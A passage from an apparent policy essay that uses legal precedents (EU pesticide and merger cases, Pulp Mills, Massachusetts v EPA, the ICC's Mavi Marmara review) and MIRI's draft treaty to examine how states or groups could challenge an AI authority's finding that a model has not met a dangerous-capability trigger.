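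Sweden later won a similar case about an authorisation for hazardous chemicals. The Commission had allowed certain uses on condition that companies using the chemicals supplied information about possible alternatives. According to the Court of Justice's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the General Court annulled the authorisation because the Commission had made a legal error when examining whether alternatives were available. An AI authority might similarly be tempted to clear a model on condition that the developer runs the missing tests later.

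### Argentina's partial victory over the pulp mills

A state outside the EU may have no decision it can ask a court to annul, in which case it has to accuse its neighbour of breaking international law. Argentina did this in 2006, after Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. Argentina won on procedure but could not show that the mills had done any harm.

A 1975 treaty between the two countries set out the steps each had to follow before building anything that might damage the river. The country planning the work had to inform CARU, a joint river commission, which had 30 days to decide whether the plan might seriously harm the other country. If CARU thought it might, or could not reach a decision, the planning country had to send its plans to the other, which had 180 days to respond. If the other country objected, the two had another 180 days to negotiate.

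Uruguay did not follow these steps. CARU asked repeatedly for information about the first mill, but Uruguay sent only a public summary of the environmental assessment, and in October 2003 it authorised the mill. It authorised the second, known as Orion or Botnia, in February 2005, and did not start sending Argentina the file until that August. Uruguay pointed out that the companies themselves had told CARU about their plans. The ICJ held in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) that this did not fulfil the duty to inform, because the treaty placed that duty on the state.

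The court ruled on 20 April 2010, almost four years after Argentina sued. By then only one mill was at issue in practice. According to the legal scholars Maljean-Dubois and Richard, the first mill's Spanish sponsors had abandoned it in September 2006. The second mill, Botnia, had been running since November 2007 because the court had refused to stop construction while the case was pending.

The judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, and by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its duty to prevent pollution. Argentina had reported deformed river organisms, chemicals from industrial detergents in the water, and a fish with raised levels of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. The court saw no clear evidence that any of this came from the mill. Uruguay had pointed out that many other factories stood along the river and that fish of that species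 travel long distances. The court also held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay.

Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill. It pointed out that Uruguay had told the court in 2006 that it was building at its own risk and might have to take the mill down if it lost. The court refused, because the treaty would have let Uruguay build once the negotiating period had ended, even without Argentina's consent, and because the mill had not broken the rules on pollution. Argentina's only remedy was the court's declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly.

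Two of the court's permanent judges, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, dissented on pollution and criticised their colleagues for not appointing independent experts to help with the science. Argentina's appointee also dissented. The procedural ruling also has critics, because earlier consultation might have led Uruguay to choose a different site, and nobody can now know whether it would have.

An AI treaty could copy the duty to notify, so that a government had to send its test results to other parties before clearing a model. Pulp Mills suggests that courts would enforce such a duty, because they can check dates and documents without judging the science. But the treaty would also have to specify a consequence for ignoring the duty, for example that the clearance has no effect until the other parties have had time to respond. Otherwise a government might reasonably decide to ignore it and accept a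 declaration of wrongdoing several years later. The treaty's time limits would also need to be much shorter than the river treaty's, which add up to 390 days, because a developer might release several new models in that time.

### Making an authority decide

Sweden and Argentina each challenged an existing approval. In Massachusetts v EPA, a climate change case, several US states instead had to get the Environmental Protection Agency to make a decision in the first place.

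The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any pollutant from new cars that the agency judges to contribute to air pollution which may endanger public health or welfare. This works much like a capability trigger, because the duty to regulate begins with a finding. In 1999 a group of private organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it had no authority over these gases and that, even if it had, regulating them then would be unwise. Massachusetts sued, along with eleven other states and several cities and campaign groups. Ten states took the EPA's side.

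The Supreme Court ruled for Massachusetts in 2007 by five votes to four. The majority held that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts decide who may sue, since they have given up powers that an independent country has, such as negotiating a treaty on emissions. It also found a concrete injury, since rising seas were covering coastal land that Massachusetts owned. The dissenters thought the link between new American cars and the lost land was far too weak. A US state challenging an AI clearance might have a harder time, because it would probably have to point to an attack that had not happened yet.

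On the main question, the court held that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the act and that the EPA had given the wrong kind of reasons for refusing. The agency had cited other government programmes and the president's negotiations with developing countries, which had nothing to do with whether the gases were dangerous. It could decline to make a finding because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgement. The court did not tell the EPA what to find. A similar rule for AI would stop an authority from avoiding a decision because a halt would be expensive or help a foreign rival, unless the law allowed it to consider these things. An authority that thought its tests were inconclusive would also have to explain why.

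The EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, ten years after the original request. In February 2026, the agency withdrew the finding and repealed the vehicle emission standards that depended on it. It relied mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, arguing that the law does not cover pollution that harms people through global climate change. Health and environmental groups and a coalition of states, again including Massachusetts, have challenged the withdrawal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

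The withdrawal shows that an authority can undo a finding without disputing the evidence behind it. Anthropic's revision of its biological weapons threshold raises a similar concern. A right to bring a reverse appeal would be easy to evade unless it also covered decisions to withdraw a finding or redefine a trigger.

### When judges can only ask for reconsideration

Massachusetts got the finding it wanted, but only after a change of president. The Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, won the right to have a decision reconsidered, but the decision stayed the same each time.

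In May 2010 Israeli forces boarded a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza, and ten people on the Mavi Marmara died as a result. The ship sailed under the flag of the Comoros, which is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and referred the incident to the court's prosecutor in 2013. In November 2014 the prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that Israeli soldiers had committed war crimes, but she declined to investigate because she did not consider the potential cases grave enough for the court.

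The ICC's founding treaty lets a state that has referred a situation ask a panel of judges to review such a refusal. In July 2015 the panel found errors in how the prosecutor had assessed the gravity of the incident and asked her to reconsider. She refused again in November 2017. A year later the panel held that she had not properly reconsidered and told her to do it again. She appealed and lost in September 2019. The appeal judges said that she had to accept the panel's interpretation of the law, but that the panel could not tell her how to weigh the facts or what to conclude. She refused a third time that December. In September 2020, more than seven years after the Comoros made its referral, the panel still had concerns about her reasoning but did not ask her to reconsider again, because it was unclear how far its powers went.

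There is a good argument for limiting the judges in this way. The prosecutor has to choose among many possible investigations on a limited budget, and judges who ordered her to pursue a case might seem biased when they later tried it. An AI authority would need less discretion, because it would be deciding whether a model had reached a stated level of ability, and the answer should not depend on how busy the authority was.

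The ICC treaty contains a stronger form of review. If the prosecutor declines to investigate solely because she thinks an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice", the judges can review the decision on their own initiative, and it then takes effect only if they confirm it. An AI treaty could combine the two forms of review. The authority would get one chance to reconsider a clearance, and if it reached the same result, the clearance would lapse unless the reviewers confirmed it. The reviewers could also send the model to a different team of testers, who would have no earlier conclusion to defend.

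### What a state could challenge under MIRI's draft

No AI treaty with a capability trigger exists. MIRI's draft agreement relies mainly on limits on computing power, but it is detailed enough to show what a state could contest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text. The draft would ban the largest training runs and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

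The United States and China would make up the Executive Council, which other states could join later. Under Article III, the council can take new decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. The council also chooses the head of that body.

Before a declared training run starts, the draft requires inspectors from both countries to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse, so China could prevent an American run from being cleared, which none of the challengers in the cases above could do.

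The position changes once training has begun, when the technical body decides whether to pause a run. Suppose the body monitors an American run, sees no "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" and lets it continue, but China disagrees. The draft has no procedure for appealing that conclusion. Even if China persuaded the body to order a pause, the United States could veto it.

China could still raise a concern under Article XI, which covers disputes. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If China was not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter. The council could order more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but only after finding a violation. Finding one presumably requires consensus, so the United States would have to agree that it had broken the agreement.

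Any party can raise a concern this way, even one without a council seat. But a country such as Barbados would have no inspectors at the training site and no vote on the outcome. The draft entitles the United States and China to everything the technical body learns, while other countries would depend on what the body or the council chose to share.

### Who can block an inspection

A party that suspects dangerous AI work at a particular site can also request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials from other parties can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No party would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The host must also approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of people acceptable to each side.

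This procedure would be fast and intrusive if it started. But approval requires consensus, and the draft does not exclude a country from the decision on whether to inspect it. The two countries most likely to host a dangerous model could each block inspections of their own territory, while every other party could be inspected against its will.

Another version of the draft, published as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by having a 15-member council approve inspections by majority. A host on the council could vote against an inspection but could not stop it alone. This version is weaker in another respect, because a proposed training run is approved automatically if the international agency does not respond within 30 days or ask for more time. Parties can appeal if the agency takes too long, but the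 text mentions no appeal against an approval.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is very different. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that asked for the inspection nor the state facing it can vote.

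| | MIRI draft | Version on the book's website | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 2 at first | 15 | 41 |
| Purpose of the vote | To approve an inspection | To approve an inspection | To stop an inspection |
| Votes needed | All members | A majority | Three quarters of all members |
| Can the host vote? | Yes, if it is on the council | Yes, if it is on the council | No |
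| Result if only the host objects | No inspection | The inspection can go ahead | The inspection goes ahead |

MIRI's choice has a practical explanation. Its draft can work only if both the United States and China join, and neither is likely to accept a council that could outvote it on national security. Each would also do its own verification, using its intelligence services and the technical body's information, so it would still have some evidence if the other blocked an inspection. The chemical weapons rule cannot be copied directly for a council of two, because no one could vote if the host and the challenger both had to abstain.

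One solution is to let each of the two countries inspect the other on request, up to the annual limit. This would be a smaller concession than it sounds, because the draft already lets each country refuse the other's declared training runs. The river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay offers a milder option. CARU also had only two member countries, which could easily disagree, but if it reached no decision, the builder had to notify its neighbour and the procedure continued. An AI treaty could likewise let an inspection, or a new test of a disputed model, go ahead if the council deadlocks. Either rule would make it easier for a rival to use inspections to harass a competitor or look for trade secrets, so the annual limit would still matter.

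The alternative to an inspection may be more dangerous. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take "protective actions" without the Executive Council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto resolutions there too. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and if its decisions in these reviews also require consensus, a member could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before acting. A country whose request for an inspection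 had just been vetoed would have less reason to wait.

Even with a better voting rule, states might bring few challenges. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations. But governments also fear revealing how they obtained their intelligence, provoking a request in return, or sending inspectors who find nothing and seem to clear the suspect. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting the technical body order a new test itself when it receives credible evidence from a whistleblower, so that no government has to make the accusation.

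## What a challenger must show and what evidence it can see

A state or campaign group's success in contesting a finding that a trigger was not met depends on how much it must show under the rules and whether it can get the evidence in time.

### What failed tests can prove

A finding that a trigger was not met amounts to a claim that no reasonable effort would get the model to show the capability. One verified success refutes that claim, while failed tests only put an upper bound on how often the model could succeed under the test conditions.

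Suppose testers let a model attack a hardened network 50 times and it never gets in. If its true chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. That falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in no more than 5.8% of attempts.

A success rate of 5% may be enough for an attacker. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. More testing lowers the upper limit on the success rate only slowly. After n failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/n, so testers need about 300 failures to get it down to 1% and about 3,000 to get it down to 0.1%. To rule out a break-in by a patient attacker, testers have to make many more attempts than the attacker would.

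The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails all 50 times for the same reason, such as a missing tool, those failures provide about as much evidence as a single failure.

The figures also don't show how the model would perform with a better elicitation method, because a success rate applies only to a particular prompt, set of tools and time limit. Suppose a model never succeeds without a certain debugging tool but succeeds half the time with it. Testers who lack the tool could run 5,000 attempts, put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.06%, and still not know how the model performs with the tool. No formula can account for methods that nobody has tried, so somebody has to judge whether the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. A challenger will often do better to question that judgement than the arithmetic.

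A successful demonstration also needs checking. A person may have helped the model at a crucial step, or the target may have had an opening its builders left by accident. One success may also not meet the trigger's definition. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns many well-protected systems, so a single break-in would not meet it.

Measurement has become harder as models have improved. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in 2026 that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

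One cause is a shortage of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

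If a trigger were set at 40 hours, a result of 5 to 66 hours would support neither a halt nor a clearance, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. A saturated test, like some of Anthropic's in August, is even less useful for clearing a model, because it gives no upper limit on the model's ability.

### How closely the reviewer looks

A reviewer can check a finding for gross error, ask whether the authority should have had serious doubts and investigated further, or decide the question from scratch. EU law has versions of all three.

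When reviewing decisions on complex science and economics, EU courts normally look for a "manifest error of assessment", along with factual mistakes, missing reasons and procedural faults. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 July 2008* (2008), on a disputed music merger, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything the authority needed to consider, and whether it can support the conclusion. But they may not replace the Commission's economic assessment with their own.

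A challenger has an easier task if it only has to raise serious doubts. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that standard for internal review in *TestBioTech and Others v Commission* (2019). A group must give concrete and precise grounds, with facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the authority's assessment, but it does not have to prove that an authorisation is unlawful. In that case, the Commission had authorised food and feed made from Monsanto's genetically modified soybean in June 2012. Three German groups asked it to reconsider, arguing among other things that nobody had properly assessed the soybean's effects on the immune system. The Commission refused, and the groups lost in both EU courts.

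The rules on evidence make a challenger's task harder. A group cannot rely in court on grounds or evidence that it left out of its original request. Nor will the judges search annexes for its argument. The German groups had attached tables of scientific literature, but the General Court disregarded them because the application itself made only a general allegation about what they showed. The charity ClientEarth complained in *Internal review procedure* that, in another case, the General Court had recited the serious-doubts test but at some points expected definitive proof.

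The ban on new evidence would be a serious obstacle in AI challenges, because someone may find a better elicitation method soon after the deadline. A drafter could let challengers add a new demonstration at any stage, or let them file a new request based on it.

Under EU state aid law, when a government notifies the Commission of a planned subsidy, the Commission carries out a preliminary examination. If that leaves doubts about whether the subsidy is lawful, the Commission must open a formal investigation, in which competitors can take part. In 2014, after a one-month preliminary examination, it cleared a British scheme that paid for reserve electricity capacity. Tempus Energy, a company that helps customers shift their electricity use, persuaded the General Court that the Commission should have had doubts. The Court of Justice quashed that judgment in 2021, as the article *Tempus and Two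 Visions of the Required Level of Diligence* recounts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that a challenger can establish serious difficulties with a body of consistent evidence, and that an incomplete examination is a sign of them. But it held that a subsidy's size, complexity or novelty is not such a sign. The Commission also does not have to look for every relevant fact. Information it lacked counts against it only if the information it had should have prompted it to ask for more.

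Under the same approach, a group could not contest a finding that a model did not meet the trigger merely because the model was large and unlike anything before it. It could argue that the test logs contained near misses that nobody followed up. It would also do well to send its own results to the authority before the finding, because the authority could otherwise say it had no reason to know about them. If the group won, the authority would have to investigate further, but the model might still pass.

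A reviewer that decides afresh gives its own answer, even if the authority's was reasonable. EU judges can do this for competition fines, but they don't for pesticides or mergers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest February 2026* (2026) covers 13 judgments about an air freight cartel, in which the General Court had reduced several airlines' fines. The General Court had also made errors in calculating SAS Cargo's fine, which shows that a second decision-maker can also get things wrong.

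Internal review is also meant to be a fresh look, because a group can argue that an authorisation is "not well founded" as well as unlawful, but the Commission reviews its own decision. An independent reviewer of AI findings could decide afresh only if it had access to the model, enough computing power, and testers at least as good as the authority's.

### Whether a clearance needs as much proof as a halt

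How closely a reviewer examines a finding is separate from how sure the authority had to be to make it. A developer might argue that the authority needs strong proof to order a halt but very little to grant clearance, because people are normally free to do what nobody has shown to be dangerous.

Sony and Bertelsmann made a similar argument about mergers. In 2004 the Commission approved a joint venture that combined most of their recorded music businesses. Impala, an association of independent music companies, had the approval annulled in 2006. On appeal, the two companies argued that the law presumes a merger to be acceptable, so the Commission needs less proof to approve one than to prohibit it.

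The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in 2008. It found no presumption either way and applied the same standard of proof to approving a merger as to blocking one. The Commission has to decide according to which outcome is most likely. EU law treats a merger as approved if the Commission misses its deadline, but the court regarded that rule as an exception for the sake of speed.

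Despite this point, the court overturned Impala's victory, partly because the lower court had treated the Commission's provisional objections as established facts. By then the Commission had re-examined the merger and approved it again, without conditions.

The court applied the same principle in 2023, this time in favour of a prohibition. The Commission had blocked a merger between the British mobile networks Three and O2, and the General Court had demanded a "strong probability" of harm to competition. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court must rule once more* (2023) explains that this standard was too strict for a decision that depends on a prediction. The law firm De Bandt notes that the Commission has to show only that harm is "more likely than not" if it blocks a merger, or the reverse if it approves one.

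An equal standard would already help someone challenging an AI clearance, but it may be too lenient if wrongly clearing a model does much more harm than wrongly halting one. Let L be the harm from clearing a model that has the dangerous ability, C the harm from halting one that lacks it, and q the probability that the model has it. Halting does less harm on average when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, or equivalently when q is greater than C/(C + L). If the two errors are equally harmful, the dividing line is 50%, as in merger law. If a wrongful clearance does nine times as much harm, the line falls to 10%. Nobody can precisely measure L for an attack that hasn't happened, so whoever drafts the rule would have to choose the ratio and defend it politically.

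Pesticide law avoids the calculation by putting the burden of proof on the producer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (quatrième chambre)* (2025), a producer must show that its substance meets the approval criteria, normally with a complete file. The Commission can approve a substance despite missing information, but only in exceptional cases, for instance if the data requirements changed after the producer applied.

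### The cypermethrin judgment

That burden of proof decided much of a case about cypermethrin, an insecticide. In 2018 EFSA identified four critical areas of concern, including a high risk to honeybees and aquatic life. The Commission asked EFSA to look at ways to reduce the risks, and in November 2021 it renewed the approval with conditions. PAN Europe requested an internal review, and the Commission refused.

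The General Court sided with the Commission in February 2024. According to Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe's action*, the court reasoned that identified risks do not rule out renewal, because the Commission can impose measures that reduce them to an acceptable level. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice overturned part of that judgment and annulled part of the Commission's refusal. It did not deny that the Commission may rely on such measures, but it required someone to show first that they would work.

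| Disputed point | General Court, 2024 | Court of Justice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the batches used in tests were representative | The national assessor was satisfied, and later checks could fill the gap | The General Court had not explained why it preferred the national assessor to EFSA |
| Harm to insects and similar animals outside the sprayed field | Member states could check later whether the safeguards were practicable | The Commission had to make sure that a safe use existed under realistic conditions |
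| Data on the eight forms of the molecule that make up cypermethrin | The Commission could request more data afterwards, as confirmation | The producers should have supplied the required data with their application |
| Long-term toxicity of the complete product | The Commission could infer that there was no problem, although the assessors had not examined the matter | The law does not presume that a product is harmless, so somebody had to establish it |

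According to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, the safeguards assumed that farmers could cut spray drift by 99%, which the group considered unrealistic. PAN Europe won in part, but its arguments about aquatic life and hormonal effects failed.

The Court of Justice reached this result even though it said judges may look only for manifest error and similar faults. This light standard was effective because the law required the producers to show safety. When the judges looked for evidence of safety, they found gaps where the Commission had relied on assumptions. The General Court could have checked one of these assumptions, about long-term toxicity, by asking for a confidential volume of the assessment, but the Court of Justice found no sign that it had done so.

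Each of the four points has a close equivalent in AI. Testers may examine a different version of the model from the one the developer later runs. An authority may clear a model now and ask for the missing tests later, or treat an ability that nobody tested as absent. It may also rely on a safeguard that is less effective in use than its reported performance suggests. For example, if a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

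These parallels hold only if the AI law places the burden on the developer, as pesticide law does on the producer. Even then, a successful challenge may not stop the activity. The Commission issued a new decision in July 2026, and PAN Europe complains in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* that the Commission began another lengthy procedure instead of banning the insecticide.

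### One AI finding under three standards

In a hypothetical case, a law requires a halt if a model, given the tools a skilled attacker would have, breaks into a hardened network in at least 10% of attempts. The authority runs 50 attempts with the developer's tools and a two-hour limit. All fail, although in three the model had reached the last stage when time ran out. The authority puts the upper limit on the success rate at 5.8%, well under 10%, and clears the model.

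A nonprofit contests the finding. It has no access to the new model, but it has tested the developer's previous one on a similar network. That model succeeded in none of 20 attempts with standard tools and in 6 of 20 with better tools. The nonprofit sent these results to the authority before the finding.

| Standard of review | What the reviewer decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross error | Whether a competent authority could have reached this finding from these tests | The clearance stands |
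| Serious doubt | Whether the unfinished attempts and the nonprofit's results called for more testing | The authority must test again, with better tools and more time |
| Fresh decision | Whether the model meets the trigger | It depends on the reviewer's own tests |

Suppose the reviewer deciding afresh runs another 50 attempts with the better tools. Ten successes would justify a halt, since a model whose true rate was exactly 10% would do that well only about 2.5% of the time. With one success, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 9.1%, so even this most thorough kind of review would confirm the finding, on better evidence.

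The result is least certain under the gross-error standard. The law refers to a skilled attacker's tools, but the authority used the developer's. A deferential reviewer might accept the developer's tools as a fair substitute. But if the law required the developer to show that its model lacked the ability, the reviewer could reason as the Court of Justice did about cypermethrin and conclude that nobody had established what the model could do with proper tools.

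Serious doubt seems the best standard for challengers without access to the model, because they can find weaknesses in a test from its description, and the remedy is another test, which should take far less time than a lawsuit. The authority might repeat much the same test and reach the same answer, just as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor reached the same answer after reconsidering the Mavi Marmara case. To prevent this, the reviewer could specify what the new test must include, such as the nonprofit's tools and a longer time limit.

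### Getting documents before the deadline

Even a challenger who only has to raise doubts needs to know how the authority tested the model. EU courts have been fairly generous about access to documents, but very slow.

The Aarhus Regulation gives special treatment to information about emissions into the environment. In March 2019, the General Court used this rule to overturn two EFSA decisions to withhold unpublished studies of glyphosate's toxicity and links to cancer. The toxicologist Anthony Tweedale brought one case, and four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, brought the other. EFSA had argued that disclosure could harm the companies that submitted the studies.

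EUbusiness' *Food agency must reveal glyphosate studies* (2019) reports that the court held that the public interest in information about the release of chemicals overrides commercial interests. The court reasoned that farmers release glyphosate on purpose, so its emissions are not hypothetical. It gave the public a right to learn the effects of those emissions as well as their size.

This rule would not help with AI, because a test of a model's hacking ability has nothing to do with emissions. A drafter could write an equivalent rule for information about what a model can do to people outside the company, but it would need to cover the tools used with the model as well as the model itself. Pesticide law has a comparable gap. The legal commentary *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* observes that the rules ensure less openness about a product's other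 ingredients than about its active substance.

Two rulings in 2026 concerned governments' positions, which can reveal whether an approval was contested internally. The Commission had banned certain plant-derived substances after a committee vote by member states. The official record showed 22 votes in favour, but when lawyers asked to see those votes, the Commission's refusal covered only 21. The lawyers suspected that it had counted an abstention as a yes, which mattered because the opponents were very close to blocking the measure. Van Vooren and Sturla (2026) describe how their firm won the case in *EU Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality for Member State Votes*. In February the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot presume such votes to be confidential and must show that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making in the particular case.

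The other ruling came on 25 March and concerned cypermethrin again. In December 2020 ClientEarth had asked for documents recording member states' positions on cypermethrin and on the fungicide mancozeb. The Commission identified 103 documents. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026), the Commission first refused access to 87, released parts of five, and noted that the other 11 were already public. It argued that disclosure would strain trust with the member states and expose a difficult decision to more outside pressure. The law requires a reasonably foreseeable risk of harm, not a purely hypothetical one.

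ClientEarth's *Secrecy in EU pesticide approvals ruled unlawful* (2026) calls the outcome a landmark win. *Tribunal de l'Union européenne, 25 mars 2026, ClientEarth AISBL c. Commission européenne* (2026), a summary by the French environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous, describes the refusal as only partly unlawful.

These victories came too late to help anyone contest the approvals. The glyphosate ruling came about 15 months after the 2017 renewal. ClientEarth waited more than five years, and by then PAN Europe had won its own case about cypermethrin. A group has only eight weeks to request an internal review, so it can use documents that arrive years later only against the next approval.

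An AI authority could avoid this by publishing its main test records on the day of the finding, or by counting the deadline from the day the challenger receives them. The second option gives the authority a reason to release the records quickly, but it leaves the developer unsure for longer whether its clearance can still be challenged.

### Sharing evidence that should stay secret

Publishing everything would be a mistake, because the full record of a hacking test may contain working attacks on software that millions of people use, and the prompts that finally drew out an ability would be as useful to a criminal as to a challenger. A study of tumours in rats may be commercially valuable, but it does not teach anyone how to poison people. Trade secrets overlap with this security problem, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's evidence about accelerated research.

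Much of what a challenger needs is less sensitive, and an authority could publish most of it without describing any attacks. A challenger can judge a test fairly well if it knows which version of the model the authority tested, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, what kinds of tools it supplied, how long each attempt lasted, and whether the developer's safeguards were switched off. It would also want to know about unfinished attempts and disagreements among the testers.

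Published summaries are easy to produce, and anyone can read them, including people abroad who would never get security clearance. But the authority or developer writes them and may leave out how close the result was, as Anthropic did in August. A fixed format would help, because readers would notice an empty box for the number of attempts more easily than a missing sentence.

Cleared experts can read the full record on the challenger's behalf. In EU merger cases, the Commission sometimes lets companies' outside advisers study confidential data in a supervised room. In some British national security cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it afterwards with the person whose interests they represent. A challenger under similar restrictions would have to trust an expert who could not explain the advice. It should at least be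 able to choose the expert from an approved list, since otherwise the authority could pick someone sympathetic to its own finding.

Experts who only read records cannot look for abilities that the original tests missed, and METR had the same limitation at Anthropic. Supervised testing addresses this by letting the challenger's experts try their own methods on the model at a secure site, where the outputs stay. Of these arrangements, only supervised testing could produce a verified success, and one is enough to refute a not-met finding.

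Supervised testing is also the most expensive and intrusive option. The developer has to supply computing power and may reveal how its model behaves to people who later work for a rival. The challenger may not want to show the developer its best elicitation methods. If the challenger also failed to elicit the capability, its failures would prove no more than the authority's did, but the developer would certainly quote them. If the authority limits the experts to two days and 20 attempts, there is a good chance they will miss the capability. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would fail all 20 about 36% of the time.

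Secrecy also causes problems when the challenger wants it. Impala gave the lower court some documents in confidence, and the court relied on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment* (2008) explains that this was an error, because the Commission could not have used those documents in its decision. An AI company's employee who leaked test results might face the same objection. It may be safest for the reviewer to treat the leak as a reason to demand the original records. The finding would then depend on evidence the developer can answer, and the employee's identity would stay out of the case.

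The three arrangements work best in sequence. Every finding would come with a summary, which a challenger could use to raise specific doubts. Cleared experts would then check those doubts against the full record, and the reviewer would order supervised testing if the record did not settle them. This would limit the most sensitive access to the few cases that needed it. If a developer refused a step, the reviewer could assume that the missing evidence would have supported the challenger. A developer that withheld evidence to protect its secrets would therefore risk losing the finding that the trigger was not met.

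## What happens to the model during the challenge and after it succeeds

A clearance normally stays in force while someone contests it. Under the EU treaties, challenging a decision in the EU courts does not suspend it unless the judges order a suspension, and the US pesticide statute has a similar rule. A challenge to an AI clearance could therefore succeed after the developer has finished training the model or published its weights.

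Some legal systems suspend a decision by default while it is being challenged. In Germany, a lawsuit against a permit normally has this effect, even if a neighbour brings the case, although lawmakers have added many exceptions and the authority can order the permit to take effect at once. EU procurement law has a narrower rule. A public body must usually wait at least ten days between choosing a supplier and signing the contract. If a rival bidder challenges the choice in that time, the body cannot sign until the reviewer has at least ruled on interim measures. Lawmakers chose this rule because a signed contract is hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is much harder to undo, so a waiting period before release would make sense even if training were allowed to continue.

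### What a challenger must show to get an interim measure

An interim measure is a temporary order that applies until the reviewer decides the case. Courts differ in the details, but a challenger must usually have an arguable case and show that waiting for the final ruling would cause serious harm that the ruling could not repair. Judges then often weigh that harm against the harm the order would cause.

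Much depends on how probable the harm has to be. In 2008, the US Supreme Court considered limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales. The appeals court had thought a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. The Supreme Court required irreparable harm to be likely, and lifted the two limits the Navy had contested. Few people challenging an AI clearance could meet that test. Someone with good reason to think there was a 5% chance of a disastrous cyberattack before the final ruling would fail it.

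Before suspending a decision, EU judges usually require the challenger to show harm to its own interests, which a nonprofit worried about everyone's safety may struggle to do. A member state can rely on harm to its population. Groups that use internal review also face the problem that suspending the Commission's refusal of their request would leave the approval in force, so judges normally see no point in it.

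The EU courts can still act quickly when the damage is plainly irreversible. In November 2017 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop most logging in the protected Białowieża Forest until it had decided the Commission's case against the country. Centuries-old trees could not be replaced if the Commission later won. The court warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it disobeyed.

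### A tuna fishery and a nuclear plant

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has restrained an activity even though its judges could not settle the scientific dispute. Japan had begun an experimental fishing programme that caught more southern bluefin tuna than the quota it had agreed with Australia and New Zealand. It argued that the programme would not threaten the stock further and would show more reliably whether it could recover. Australia and New Zealand feared that the extra catch could endanger the stock's existence. They began arbitration in July 1999 and asked ITLOS to restrain Japan until the arbitrators could take over.

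In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Japan called the dispute scientific rather than legal. The judges acknowledged that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but all three countries in the dispute agreed that the tuna stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. The judges held that the situation was urgent and that the countries should act with "prudence and caution."

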